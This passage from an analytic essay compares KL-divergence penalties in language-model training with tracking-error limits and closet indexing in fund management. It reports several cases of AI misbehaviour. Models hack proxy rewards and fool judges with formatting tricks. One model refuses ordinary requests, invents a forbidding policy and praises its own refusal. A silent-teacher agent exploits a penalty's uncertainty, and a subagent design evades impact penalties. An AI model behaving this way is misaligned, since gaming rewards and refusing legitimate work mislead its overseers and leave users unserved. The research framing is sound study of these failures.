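In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time, yet its average proxy reward is at least 10 units higher. If true quality has light tails, a divergence near zero keeps average quality close to the reference's, so almost all of the extra reward is error.

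The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. According to the paper, the danger is greater under a fixed cap than under a fixed price. Once the proxy reward is very high, a policy at its cap gains more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. Under a fixed price, a policy can instead keep moving further from the default, and its quality may improve as it does.

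Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. The paper proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering the penalty for deviating raises true quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. The paper suggests this is probably because errors and quality are related, since the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score often make an answer worse.

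Scores from common reward models appear to have light tails. The paper used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found nothing like the theorem's policies. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

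### A penalty that reacts to extreme ratios

For rewards with heavier tails, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y \rho(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. Higher orders give more weight to outputs that have become many times as likely as they were under the default. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the order-2 divergence is 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8 nats. It rises as the hack becomes rarer and more extreme, while the KL divergence falls.

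The best policy also changes. Under a KL penalty, each output's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Under an order-2 limit, it grows only in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and outputs below the threshold get zero probability. An output 1,000 units above the threshold gets ten times the boost of an output 100 units above it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits the average proxy reward for a family of distributions that includes many with heavy tails but no power laws. Under a power law, a low-order budget can fail. If the chance of a score above t is 1/t^1.5, the order-2 divergence of the same scheme goes to zero, and only orders above 3 prevent this. A developer who fears very heavy tails therefore has to know roughly how heavy they are, or cap the reward. A cap solves the problem in settings where very high scores are meaningless, but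 it would teach a trading agent to ignore large losses.

Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models gave light-tailed scores on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it mostly rose and leveled off. The pattern was similar when a policy attacked a reward model directly with meaningless token sequences.

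The experiments used a penalty weight of 1 throughout. For the same pair of policies, Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same weight makes for a stricter penalty. Some of the improvement could come from that strictness. Comparing the results with KL penalties at several higher weights would help show how much.

### When the reference is only an imitation

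Even with a good distance measure, the reference may allow behavior that no trusted person would show. The usual reference is a language model trained to predict human text, and in an unfamiliar situation even a good model cannot predict with confidence what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can exploit this uncertainty while using little of its deviation budget.

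They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people act as they always have until some new event happens, and from then on do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Until the event, this hypothesis predicts people's behavior as well as the ordinary one does. If a program needs Δ extra bits to describe the switch, the hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the ordinary one. An agent that acts on it after the event then has a total divergence from the imitator of at most

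$$\Delta\,\ln 2 \;\text{ nats}$$

Twenty extra bits come to 13.9 nats for the rest of the agent's life. More training data helps very little, because it rules out switches at events that have already happened, while simple events that have never happened remain for an extremely long time. If the reference were the trusted people themselves, an act they would never commit would have probability zero and an infinite penalty. An imitator gives that act a small probability, so the penalty is finite and no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid the act.

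Their experiment used a chat between a teacher and a student. The open model Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and an agent trained from the same model wrote the teacher's. A second model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The network's design held the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned the neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not establish the silence reliably, but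 it used nearly its whole budget trying. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

With a total budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. Sabbaghi and colleagues' limit of 0.3 nats per token would allow 77 nats in a conversation of this length, almost four times what the silent teacher needed.

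The experiment shows clearly that an agent can make a lasting change and be penalized for it only once. It is weaker evidence for the theory about uncertainty, because language models tend to continue any pattern that has started, and that tendency alone could keep the penalty for silence low. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not confirm that strategies close to the maximum reward are usually simple, which is another step in their argument.

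Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the trusted people. Nobody can compute the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. An agent that often has to ask for help would also be slow, though they prove that it needs to ask less over time.

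### Whether a KL penalty stops reward hacking in practice

In some tests, the penalty does almost nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions using scores from a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. Without a penalty, the training judge's scores rose to nearly the maximum while the gold judge's fell. With penalty weights (β) of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the model hacked the reward in a similar way each time.

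Ackermann and colleagues found a large benefit in one case and a loss in another. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In some runs, a program checked the answers. In others, a language model with access to the correct answer graded them from 1 to 5, and the trained model could fool it with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. Gradient regularization is their direct penalty on sharpness. The table shows the share of test problems each model actually solved.

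| Reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

In the first row, the KL penalty kept the model useful when it would otherwise have been ruined. In the last row, it lowered the score by eight points. The reward probably explains much of this difference, because the program in the last row was hard to game and so left little for the penalty to prevent.

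The penalty's effect also depends on the starting model. Raising the smaller model from 3% to 52% correct requires a divergence of at least 1.1 nats per answer, while raising the larger one from 37.5% to 73% requires only 0.26. The same penalty rate therefore penalizes the smaller model's real improvement more. Some of its early failures were probably correct answers in the wrong format, but the penalty applies to learning a format as well. The larger penalty would also explain why the smaller model benefited so little with the hackable judge, where the 3.5-point difference is within the variation between runs.

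It is harder to say why the penalty rescued a model in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment but did not help in the Llama experiment. Their judge had access to the correct answer, so solving the problem reliably earned a high score, and the larger model could already do that more than a third of the time. Open-ended instructions have no answer key, and responses the judge wrongly scores highly may be closer to the reference than real improvements are.

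The scale of the reward also differed. Liu and colleagues divided each score by the standard deviation within a group of eight answers to the same prompt. As the answers become more alike, this magnifies the remaining differences in score. If the standard deviation is only 0.05 points, a β of 0.1 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.005 points per nat on the original scale. Ackermann and colleagues left out this division, so their penalty did not shrink in the same way. The studies differ in too many ways to say which explanation matters most, but a developer can check whether reward scale matters by recording the spread of scores along with β.

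Models can also learn to fool the gold judge. When Liu and colleagues trained models with a judge that reasons before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose too, even though the outputs were bad. The Llama model refused ordinary requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. This strategy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. These runs had no KL penalty. The original model would hardly ever write such text, so a record of the divergence from it would probably have shown that something had changed, even while both judges gave high scores.

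The methods that did better than a KL penalty in these tests change how training uses the reward. One is gradient regularization. Another, from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a bonus for answers that the proxy rates highly but the policy rarely gives. This discourages the policy from relying on a single answer that the proxy may have overrated. The method's gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, another standard training method. However, a developer without a gold model would not know when to stop training to get these peak scores.

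### Making large bets look small

Fund managers face a different temptation, because their reward is a real return and the measure of risk is often easier to exploit. A tracking-error forecast relies on estimated covariances, some of which are too low by chance. A manager who uses software to maximize expected return per unit of forecast risk will take large positions where those errors make the risk look small.

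If the forecast comes straight from T past returns on N stocks, and returns are normally distributed, the realized figure is approximately

$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{realized}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{TE}_{\text{forecast}}}{1-N/T}$$

If a fund estimates risk from 250 days of returns on 100 stocks and optimizes to a forecast tracking error of 4%, its actual tracking error is 6.7%. With 500 days of returns, it is 5%. The forecast would not have this bias if the manager chose her positions without looking at the estimates. Commercial risk models reduce the problem by describing stocks with a limited number of shared factors, but an optimizer can then favor risks that the factors leave out, possibly without the manager knowing.

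Calm markets have a similar effect. If a fund's bets have a forecast tracking error of 4% and volatility halves, the forecast falls to 2%. The manager can then double every bet without breaking a 4% limit. When volatility returns to normal, the fund's tracking error is 8%.

A fund's results can stray far beyond such a limit. In 2008, Norway's sovereign wealth fund had a limit of 1.5 percentage points on expected tracking error and trailed its benchmark by 3.4 points. If returns were normally distributed, a manager without skill who used the whole limit would have a shortfall that large about once in 85 years. Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer evaluated the fund's active management for the Norwegian government in 2009 and traced about 70% of the variation in its active returns to common factors. Many positions that looked separate were exposed to the same risks. This can happen without any gaming,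 but a manager could also deliberately exploit the gap between expected and actual risk. Clients can narrow that gap by also testing the fund's current positions against the volatility and correlations of past crises.

Active share has the opposite weakness, since a manager can raise it without taking much risk. Suppose an index holds 20 stocks at 5% each, and a fund replaces every one with a close substitute from outside the index. All the stocks, including the substitutes, have a volatility of 25%. Each stock has a correlation of 0.9 with its substitute, and the return differences are uncorrelated across pairs. The fund's active share is 100%, but its tracking error is only 2.5%. If the fund replaces only half the stocks, its active share is 50% and its tracking error is 1.8%.

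An even simpler trick is to swap share classes of a company that has two in the index, such as Alphabet in the S&P 500. A fund that exchanges all of one class for the other raises its active share by that class's weight and still owns the same company. A manager accused of closet indexing has an obvious reason to make such trades, though one can rarely tell from the holdings alone why she made them. Clients who also check tracking error would notice that the fund still moves with its index.

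In AI training, the estimate of KL divergence can have a similar flaw. The average log-ratio is a valid estimate only if the outputs are sampled from the policy's own probabilities. The training guide for TRL, the library that Lambert discusses, warns about software that interferes with sampling, for example by blocking the end-of-text token until an answer reaches a minimum length. A model can then put almost all its probability on the blocked token. The tokens it writes instead have a much lower probability under the new policy than under the reference, so the estimated divergence becomes negative and the penalty increases the reward.

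If the policy gives a written token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is −6.2. At a β of 0.1, the model earns 0.62 units of reward for that token and 31 units for fifty such tokens. According to the guide, exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the task. A true KL divergence is never negative, so an estimate that stays below zero over many samples is a reliable warning of the bug.

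### Moving deviations to where nobody counts them

A manager can also choose when to take her risk. If a client checks only the tracking error for the whole year, a fund with a limit of 4% can run at 2% through June and at 5.3% from July. A manager who has fallen behind has a reason to increase her risk late in the year. Suppose she trails her index by 5 points at mid-year and has no skill. Her chance of catching up by December is about 4% with a tracking error of 4%, and about 19% with a tracking error of 8%. Her clients bear the larger losses if the bets fail, while she may gain a good deal from new money if they succeed.

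Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behavior in 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds losing at mid-year increased their volatility in the rest of the year more than winning funds did. They compared annual fund rankings to a tournament in which the leaders protect their position and the others gamble.

Later work weakened this conclusion. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found the same pattern in monthly returns but not in daily returns, which measure volatility more precisely. Busse attributed the monthly result to correlations between one day's return and the next, which bias monthly estimates of volatility. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that managers who were behind at mid-year tended to reduce risk relative to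 the leaders when losing their jobs was the main concern, and to increase it when their jobs were safer. Managers do have an incentive to shift risk, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that those who are behind take more of it. A client can remove much of the opportunity to shift risk by measuring tracking error over short periods throughout the year.

Impact penalties for AI agents also depend on when someone measures the impact. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, the single-step penalty did not count most of an effect that occurred two steps later, even though the agent did nothing deceptive.

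An agent can also avoid the penalty by building a helper, as Stuart Armstrong described in a 2020 series of posts, *Subagents and impact measures*. In the earlier example of attainable utility preservation, two auxiliary goals are worth 5 and 10 to the agent if it does nothing. If it builds a powerful, obedient helper, those values might rise to 50 and 100, and the penalty would be large. But it could instead build a helper that carries out the main task and also restrains its maker, so that the values stay at 5 and 10. The penalty is then close to zero, whatever the helper does to the rest of the world.

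Armstrong's examples are thought experiments and small grid worlds, and an agent would need considerable ability to build such a helper unaided. Today's language-model agents can start a helper much more easily and often delegate work to copies of themselves, although developers rarely train them under this kind of penalty. Fund clients face the same problem when a manager buys shares in another fund, and they can solve it by counting that fund's stocks as the manager's own. A developer can apply the same rule by counting every helper's actions against the budget of the agent that started it.

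## Staying too close to the baseline

A manager can also fail a client by barely using her deviation budget. She then runs a closet index fund, where the client pays for her judgment but gets something close to the index. European regulators have spent years looking for such funds and have found it easy to list suspects but hard to prove a case. Determining whether training has really changed a model is difficult in much the same way.

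### Why managers hug the index

Cremers and Curtis (2016), in *Do Mutual Fund Investors Get What They Pay for*, admit that the reasons managers stay close to the index are partly speculation, but the incentives are easy to describe. Research on companies is expensive, and a manager who wants to save on it can safely copy the index because clients judge her against it. As a fund grows, a good idea about a small company also makes less difference to the fund's return.

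Most mutual funds also charge a percentage of all the money they manage, whatever the performance. To use invented numbers, suppose a fund with $10 billion charges 1%, or $100 million a year. Beating the index by 3 points would attract 5% more money, and trailing it by 3 points would drive away 10%. A bet with an even chance of either outcome lowers the fund's expected fees by $2.5 million a year. A new fund with $10 million might triple in size after a good year and shrink by half after a bad one, so the same bet raises its expected fees by 75%. Cremers and Curtis expect small funds to try for exceptional returns and large ones to protect the money they have. This fits a Morningstar study of European funds, which found no fund with an active share below 60% among the smallest firms, according to EFAMA (2016), the trade association of European fund managers.

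Fear of losing their jobs can also keep managers close to the index. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele found that when dismissal was the main worry, managers who were behind at mid-year tended to reduce risk relative to the leaders. The low odds of beating the index also discourage large deviations. Shaw (2026), in *Active management keeps losing to passive. Why some advisors still use it*, reports Morningstar's finding that active managers beat low-cost index trackers only 27% of the time over 12 months. A manager who stays close to the index will trail it by roughly her fee almost every year, but clients seem to forgive a small, steady shortfall more easily than a large one.

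A different fee could change the incentive. MarketWatch's *New SEC rules would fleece everyday investors to enrich Wall Street* (2026), an opinion piece, attacks an American proposal to allow one-sided performance fees, which reward a manager for beating the index but don't penalize her for trailing it. Such a fee would make hugging the index less attractive, but it would also give her a reason to gamble with her clients' money.

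### What the client pays for the active part

Take a fund that charges 1% and has an active share of 30%, at a time when an index fund costs 0.1%. The client could have bought the other 70% of the portfolio through the index fund. The extra 0.9 points therefore pay for the active 30% alone, and

$$\text{break-even lead} = \frac{\text{fee}-\text{index fund's fee}}{\text{active share}} = \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3 \text{ points a year}$$

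The stocks in that 30% have to beat the ones they replaced by 3 percentage points a year for the client to do as well as in the index fund. With an active share of 90%, 1 point would be enough.

The break-even lead rises whenever index funds get cheaper, even if the active manager changes nothing. Funds Europe's *Vanguard reduces fees on FTSE All-World Ucits ETF* (2026) reports a fee cut from 0.19% to 0.14% in July 2026. For a global fund with a 1% fee and an active share of 30%, that raises the break-even lead from 2.7 to about 2.9 percentage points.

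Cremers and Curtis use a closely related figure, the Active Fee, which is the full price of a fund's active part if the rest is charged at the index fund's rate. In the example it is 3.1%. They found many American funds with an Active Fee above the roughly 2% that hedge funds charge on assets. But a fund with a low active share is not always a bad deal, because a client who pays very little for it has not lost much. EFAMA cites an earlier version of their study, in which funds with a low active share had an average Active Fee of 1.54%, compared with 1.36% for all funds, with individual fees in the low group ranging from 0.20% to 6.80%.

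### How regulators screen for closet indexers

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ran the best-known screen. Its February 2016 statement, *Supervisory work on potential closet index tracking*, describes a sample of more than 2,600 equity funds that had over €50 million each in assets, dated from before 2005, charged more than 0.65%, and did not present themselves as index trackers. ESMA could get data for only 1,251 of them, covering 2012 to 2014, and applied three sets of cut-offs. R² is the share of the variation in a fund's return that movements in its index explain.

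| Cut-offs | Funds flagged | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Active share below 60%, tracking error below 4% | 15% | 188 |
| Active share below 50%, tracking error below 3% | 7% | 88 |
| The same, and R² above 0.95 | 5% | 63 |

Later accounts sometimes misreport the first row. *Closet index funds* (Demartini and Mosson, 2018), a staff study for the French regulator AMF, gives the active-share cut-off as 60% in the text and 50% in a footnote. ESMA's figure is 60%.

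ESMA then read the flagged funds' documents and removed the funds that disclosed that they followed an index or had little freedom to depart from it. The vast majority described themselves as active.

Danieli and colleagues later screened funds by their returns alone, flagging those with a tracking error below 3%, an R² above 95%, and a beta (how far the fund moves, on average, when the index moves by 1%) between 0.95 and 1.05. Among 3,206 funds, the screen flagged about 5% in 2017 and 11% in 2018. Managers are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a year. Most of the increase came from funds that were close to the cut-offs and could cross them when market conditions changed.

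Ireland's central bank examined all 2,550 Irish funds that called themselves active. Sheen reports in *Central Bank of Ireland cracks down on 182 closet tracker funds* that 182 of them, or 7%, met ESMA's definition of a closet tracker. Cremers and Curtis estimate that closet indexers hold about 10% of mutual fund assets in the United States, 44% in Finland, 56% in Sweden and 58% in Poland.

### False positives

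The figures for small countries probably owe something to their stock markets. EFAMA reproduces a comparison of 22 indexes by the Brandes Institute, in which the median fund's active share was roughly

$$91\% - 0.91 \times (\text{share of the index in its ten largest stocks})$$

The median active share is 73% when the ten largest stocks make up 20% of the index, but 37% when they make up 60%. At 60%, more than half the funds would fall below even ESMA's stricter active-share cut-off. European rules add to the problem by barring a fund from holding more than 10% of its assets in one stock, so a manager who likes a company that already makes up 10% of the index cannot overweight it.

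Demartini and Mosson note that a manager may sensibly move closer to the index in a falling market, and a screen covering those months will flag her as an index hugger. They also note that European funds disclose their holdings voluntarily, so a screen based on active share covers only the funds that choose to disclose.

Denmark's regulator flagged 22 of 188 funds in the second round of its analysis, examined each one, and could not establish that any was a closet indexer. The AMF could not confirm that certain French funds on ESMA's list were closet trackers. EFAMA concludes that a few statistics cannot identify a closet indexer. EFAMA represents the firms under suspicion, but ESMA agrees that its own statistics are only a first step.

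I don't think the Danish and French results prove that the screens were wrong. A regulator has to show that a fund broke a promise, and a fund with a vague prospectus has promised very little. In Ireland, for example, the central bank had investigated 62 of its 182 funds by July 2019 and taken action on 57, according to Sheen. Yet Dechert's *Central Bank of Ireland’s Thematic Review on Closet Indexing* (2019), a law firm's briefing, notes that the review made no findings of closet indexing. The complaints were about what the funds had told investors and how their boards had supervised them. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic Review of Closet Indexing* (2019) mentions funds that aimed to beat their index by less than the fee on some share classes. Investors in those classes would have trailed the index even if the manager had hit her target.

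EFAMA also warns that a fixed cut-off would push managers to take more risk just to clear it. They might be able to clear it without taking more risk, since swapping one of a company's share classes for another would raise active share.

### Whether more active funds perform better

Petajisto's 2013 study found that the most active stock pickers beat their benchmarks after fees, while closet indexers trailed theirs. Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski of the fund manager AQR disputed this in *Deactivating Active Share* (2015). According to EFAMA's summary, they argued that the result came from differences between the funds' benchmarks. When they compared funds that shared a benchmark, the difference in performance between the most and least active funds was no longer distinguishable from zero.

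Cremers and Petajisto replied that AQR had changed the test. AQR ranked funds separately for each benchmark and then pooled the ranks, while the original work sorted funds by the level of active share. A fund ranked near the top for a concentrated index can have a lower active share than one ranked near the bottom for a broad index. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Cremers helped invent the measure, and he and Curtis use an AQR fund as one of their two case studies of low active share.

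Other evidence is inconclusive on whether higher active share improves returns. In Morningstar's European data for 2010 to 2015, stock pickers trailed their benchmarks by an average of 0.93 percentage points a year and did no better than closet indexers. Results varied more among funds with higher active share. Funds below 60% finished between 4.0 points a year ahead of their benchmark and 5.0 behind, while funds above 60% finished between 6.7 ahead and 11.0 behind. Cremers and Pareek found that high active share improved returns only for managers who held their stocks for a long time.

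Danieli and colleagues found that the funds they flagged performed worse, with alpha (the return that exposure to the index doesn't explain) 0.88 points lower. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the average alpha in their data is 9.7 points, which is hard to believe as an annual figure. The link between active share and performance after costs lost statistical significance when they measured active share against the benchmark in each fund's own prospectus and controlled for other characteristics.

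So a client has weak grounds for expecting a very active fund to beat the index, but much better grounds for objecting to a closet indexer's price. The flagged funds were less than 0.1 percentage points a year cheaper than other active funds. In 2018, active funds in the EU cost 1.42% on average and passive ones about 0.3%.

### What regulators and courts have punished

By the end of 2017, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had reviewed 84 suspect funds. Ahern, Brennand and colleagues report in *FCA Publishes Webpage on Review of Closet Trackers* that the FCA found 20 of them described their management adequately, and that funds and investors had received £34 million in compensation. A year later, according to the FCA's *Closet trackers* page, the review covered 96 funds, 25 of which had adequate descriptions, and total compensation was still £34 million. Many of the other funds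 only had to clarify their wording. *In the closet with “Closet Tracking*, by Simmons & Simmons, cites an FCA estimate that about £109 billion was held in expensive active funds that closely mirrored the market. The compensation is small compared with that amount, though many of those funds may have broken no rule.

The clearest case was Henderson, now part of Janus Henderson, where Alankar and colleagues work. In November 2011 its managers decided to run two funds, one for Japan and one for North America, much less actively. They told nearly all the affected institutional investors and offered to waive their management fees, but told none of the retail investors, who kept paying 0.75% or 1.5% a year until August 2016. Investors left paying full fees were charged £1,784,465 more than they would have paid for a passive fund. The FCA fined Henderson £1,867,900 in 2019, and the firm also compensated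 those investors.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2019) explains how the firm's own oversight missed this for so long. Henderson regularly checked funds against their objectives but left these two out because it lacked suitable measures for them. In 2014 the matter reached a risk committee, which discussed it for nine months without noticing that retail clients were still paying the old fee. Nobody needed a statistical screen to prove the case, because the managers had made an explicit decision and told most of the institutional investors about it.

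Norway's courts had no such admission to rely on. The fund company DNB charged about 180,000 investors 1.8% a year for an actively managed Norwegian fund while selling index funds for 0.3%. From 2010 to 2014 the fund had an average active share of 12.25% and a tracking error of 1.28%, below DNB's internal target of 2% to 4%. The concentration of the Norwegian market could not explain these figures, because they were the lowest of any active Norwegian fund in the comparisons before the court.

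By the formula above, the active part had to beat the stocks it replaced by 12.2 points a year for investors to match DNB's own index fund. Put another way, the whole fund needed a lead of 1.5 points before fees. If a manager has no skill and results are normally distributed, the chances of getting there by luck are:

| Tracking error | In one year | On average over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28% | 12% | 0.4% |
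| 4% | 35% | 20% |

DNB argued that it had done the research, and that neither active share nor tracking error measures the quality of research. The fund had also beaten its index by 2.13 percentage points a year after expenses from 2005 to 2009, supposedly with the same strategy. In *DNB Asset Management AS v. The Norwegian Consumer Council* (2020), the Supreme Court of Norway gave this record little weight because roughly half the lead came from 2009 alone, in the aftermath of the financial crisis. The court accepted that the research was real but considered it less important if it never led to larger departures from the index.

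The court asked what an ordinary investor would have expected from the fund's documents, which promised the "highest possible relative performance". It concluded that the fund's risk relative to the index should have been somewhere in the middle of the range, but set no minimum active share. DNB had to return 0.8 percentage points of the fee for each year, a total of about 286 million kroner, plus the returns investors had lost on that money. The extra fee counted as a loss because an investor who wanted only a little active management could have paid less by splitting her money between an index fund and a more active fund.

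Later penalties have been smaller. JD Supra reports a fine of €117,600 in November 2022 that grew out of the Irish review.

### What hugging looks like in an AI system

A developer whose model barely changes in training has wasted the run, but she hasn't misled anyone unless she sells the model as better or safer than the one it came from. Her customers then pay for a departure from the baseline that they didn't get, as DNB's customers did.

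Such a claim would be hard to keep up about general ability, because anyone with access to both models can give them the same test, and a copy gets the same score. It is easier to keep up about safety, because a model can look changed on the requests people usually try and behave like its reference elsewhere. The Llama-2 chat model that Qi and colleagues studied is close to an example, since its safety training had mostly changed the opening words of its answers and an attacker could often get past them. I doubt that anyone intended this, since the training rewarded refusals and changing the opening was enough to produce them.

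An agent can also avoid penalties by not acting. In the SafeLife experiments, agents with a high impact penalty stopped moving. An office agent that answered every request with a question would commit no violations on SABENCH and still get credit for 22% of the tasks, because the benchmark counts ambiguous tasks as completed. The agent's incentive is similar to the manager's. If a scoring rule penalizes every bad departure and gives little credit for good ones, staying at the default is the best policy. The remedy is to count unfinished tasks and needless questions alongside violations.

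### Whether training takes a model beyond its base

A broader suspicion is that reinforcement learning adds no abilities the base model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let each model attempt a problem k times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. Models trained on checkable answers beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given many attempts, often dozens or hundreds.

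In an invented example of how this can happen, training raises the base model's chance of solving each problem from 5% to 60% for half the problems and lowers it from 1% to zero for the other half.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 4 | 11% | 49% |
| 32 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Training has made the model reliable at one skill and removed another that it barely had. Yue and colleagues interpret their results in roughly this way. The trained models' solutions were mostly ones the base models already gave a reasonable probability, so training had made them easier to find. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ones. The Qwen Pilot Team's 2026 token study also supports this interpretation, since the trained models usually chose a token already among the base model's top three.

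A model can pass a test of ability by luck if it gets hundreds of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions, using the light KL penalty and reference resets described earlier. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, training added little at high k or reduced the range of problems solved, as in the other study.

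The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a solution only after the model has found it. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and gets 16 attempts per visit, it succeeds at least once on 15% of visits. A short run may visit the problem only once or twice and learn nothing from it. Over 20 visits, the chance of at least one success rises to 96%. Longer training on more varied tasks gives rare solutions more chances to appear, and resets keep the penalty from pulling the model back afterwards. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and ProRL's was small, so neither shows a limit on what larger runs can achieve.

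Even if Yue and colleagues were right about every model, "closet indexing" would be the wrong term. A fund's client can buy the index cheaply. The customer's equivalent is to run the base model many times and keep the best answer. In the example, matching one model's limit this way takes about 30 attempts, and the customer needs some way to recognize a right answer. A program can do that for a mathematics problem with a known result, but for most of what people ask, checking the answers is expensive. A model that is right the first time is therefore worth paying for, even if its base model could eventually have produced the same answer.

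### Why a small distance proves little

A low active share at least puts a ceiling on how much a fund can gain from ordinary stock picking. A small KL divergence puts a much looser ceiling on a model. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, a policy that always solves it can be as close as

$$\ln\frac{1}{p}\ \text{nats}$$

For a problem that the reference solves one time in ten, that is 2.3 nats. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens it averages 0.0023 nats per token, which in most training logs would look like staying close to the reference, even though the model has gone from usually wrong to always right. A small divergence can also hide a loss. In the example above, losing the second skill entirely adds only 0.01 nats on those problems, so a developer who watches the divergence would not notice the loss.

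A small distance can also be appropriate. A manager who sees no good opportunities should stay near her index for a while, and a model should stay near its reference on questions the reference already answers well. Cremers and Curtis begin to doubt the manager's explanation when the overlap lasts for years. For a model, the corresponding warning sign is a small distance on tasks where the reference was failing.

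The Norwegian court's method applies to AI models better than any cut-off does. The court started from what DNB had promised and then looked at what the fund did. A developer who says a new model is safer can publish the rate of harmful answers for both it and its reference model on the same requests, including ones where an attacker has written the opening. If she says it reasons better, she can compare the two models on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts. The size of the training run can't replace these comparisons, just as DNB's research budget couldn't replace evidence of what the fund did.

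## How the penalty distorts behavior

A penalty on distance from the default applies to safer departures as well as riskier ones. Suppose the stock market has a volatility of 15% a year. One fund keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash. Another borrows enough to invest 150% of its money in the index. Both have a tracking error of 7.5%, because each fund's return differs from the index's by half the market's return. But the first fund has a volatility of 7.5% and the second 22.5%.

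KL divergence also doesn't distinguish between deviations that add risk and those that reduce it. If the reference takes some risky action 10% of the time, policies that take it 20% of the time and 2.4% of the time are both 0.044 nats away. Only the reward can favor one direction over the other, so if the reward leaves out the risk, the penalty won't correct for the omission.

### Why a tracking-error limit keeps the index's faults

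In *A Mean/Variance Analysis of Tracking Error* (1992), Richard Roll proved that a manager who minimizes tracking error for a given lead over the index generally ends up with an inefficient portfolio. This means that some other portfolio has the same expected return and less total risk. The proof is short in the notation of Palomba and Riccetti (2013), in *Asset Management with TEV and VaR Constraints*. Let μ stand for expected return and σ² for variance, and let C be the least volatile portfolio available. The lowest possible variance for a given return is

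$$\sigma^2_{\text{efficient}}(\mu) = \sigma_C^2 + \frac{(\mu-\mu_C)^2}{d}$$

where the square root of d is the best information ratio that the available stocks allow. If a manager beats the index B by an expected G points with as little tracking error as possible, her fund's total variance is

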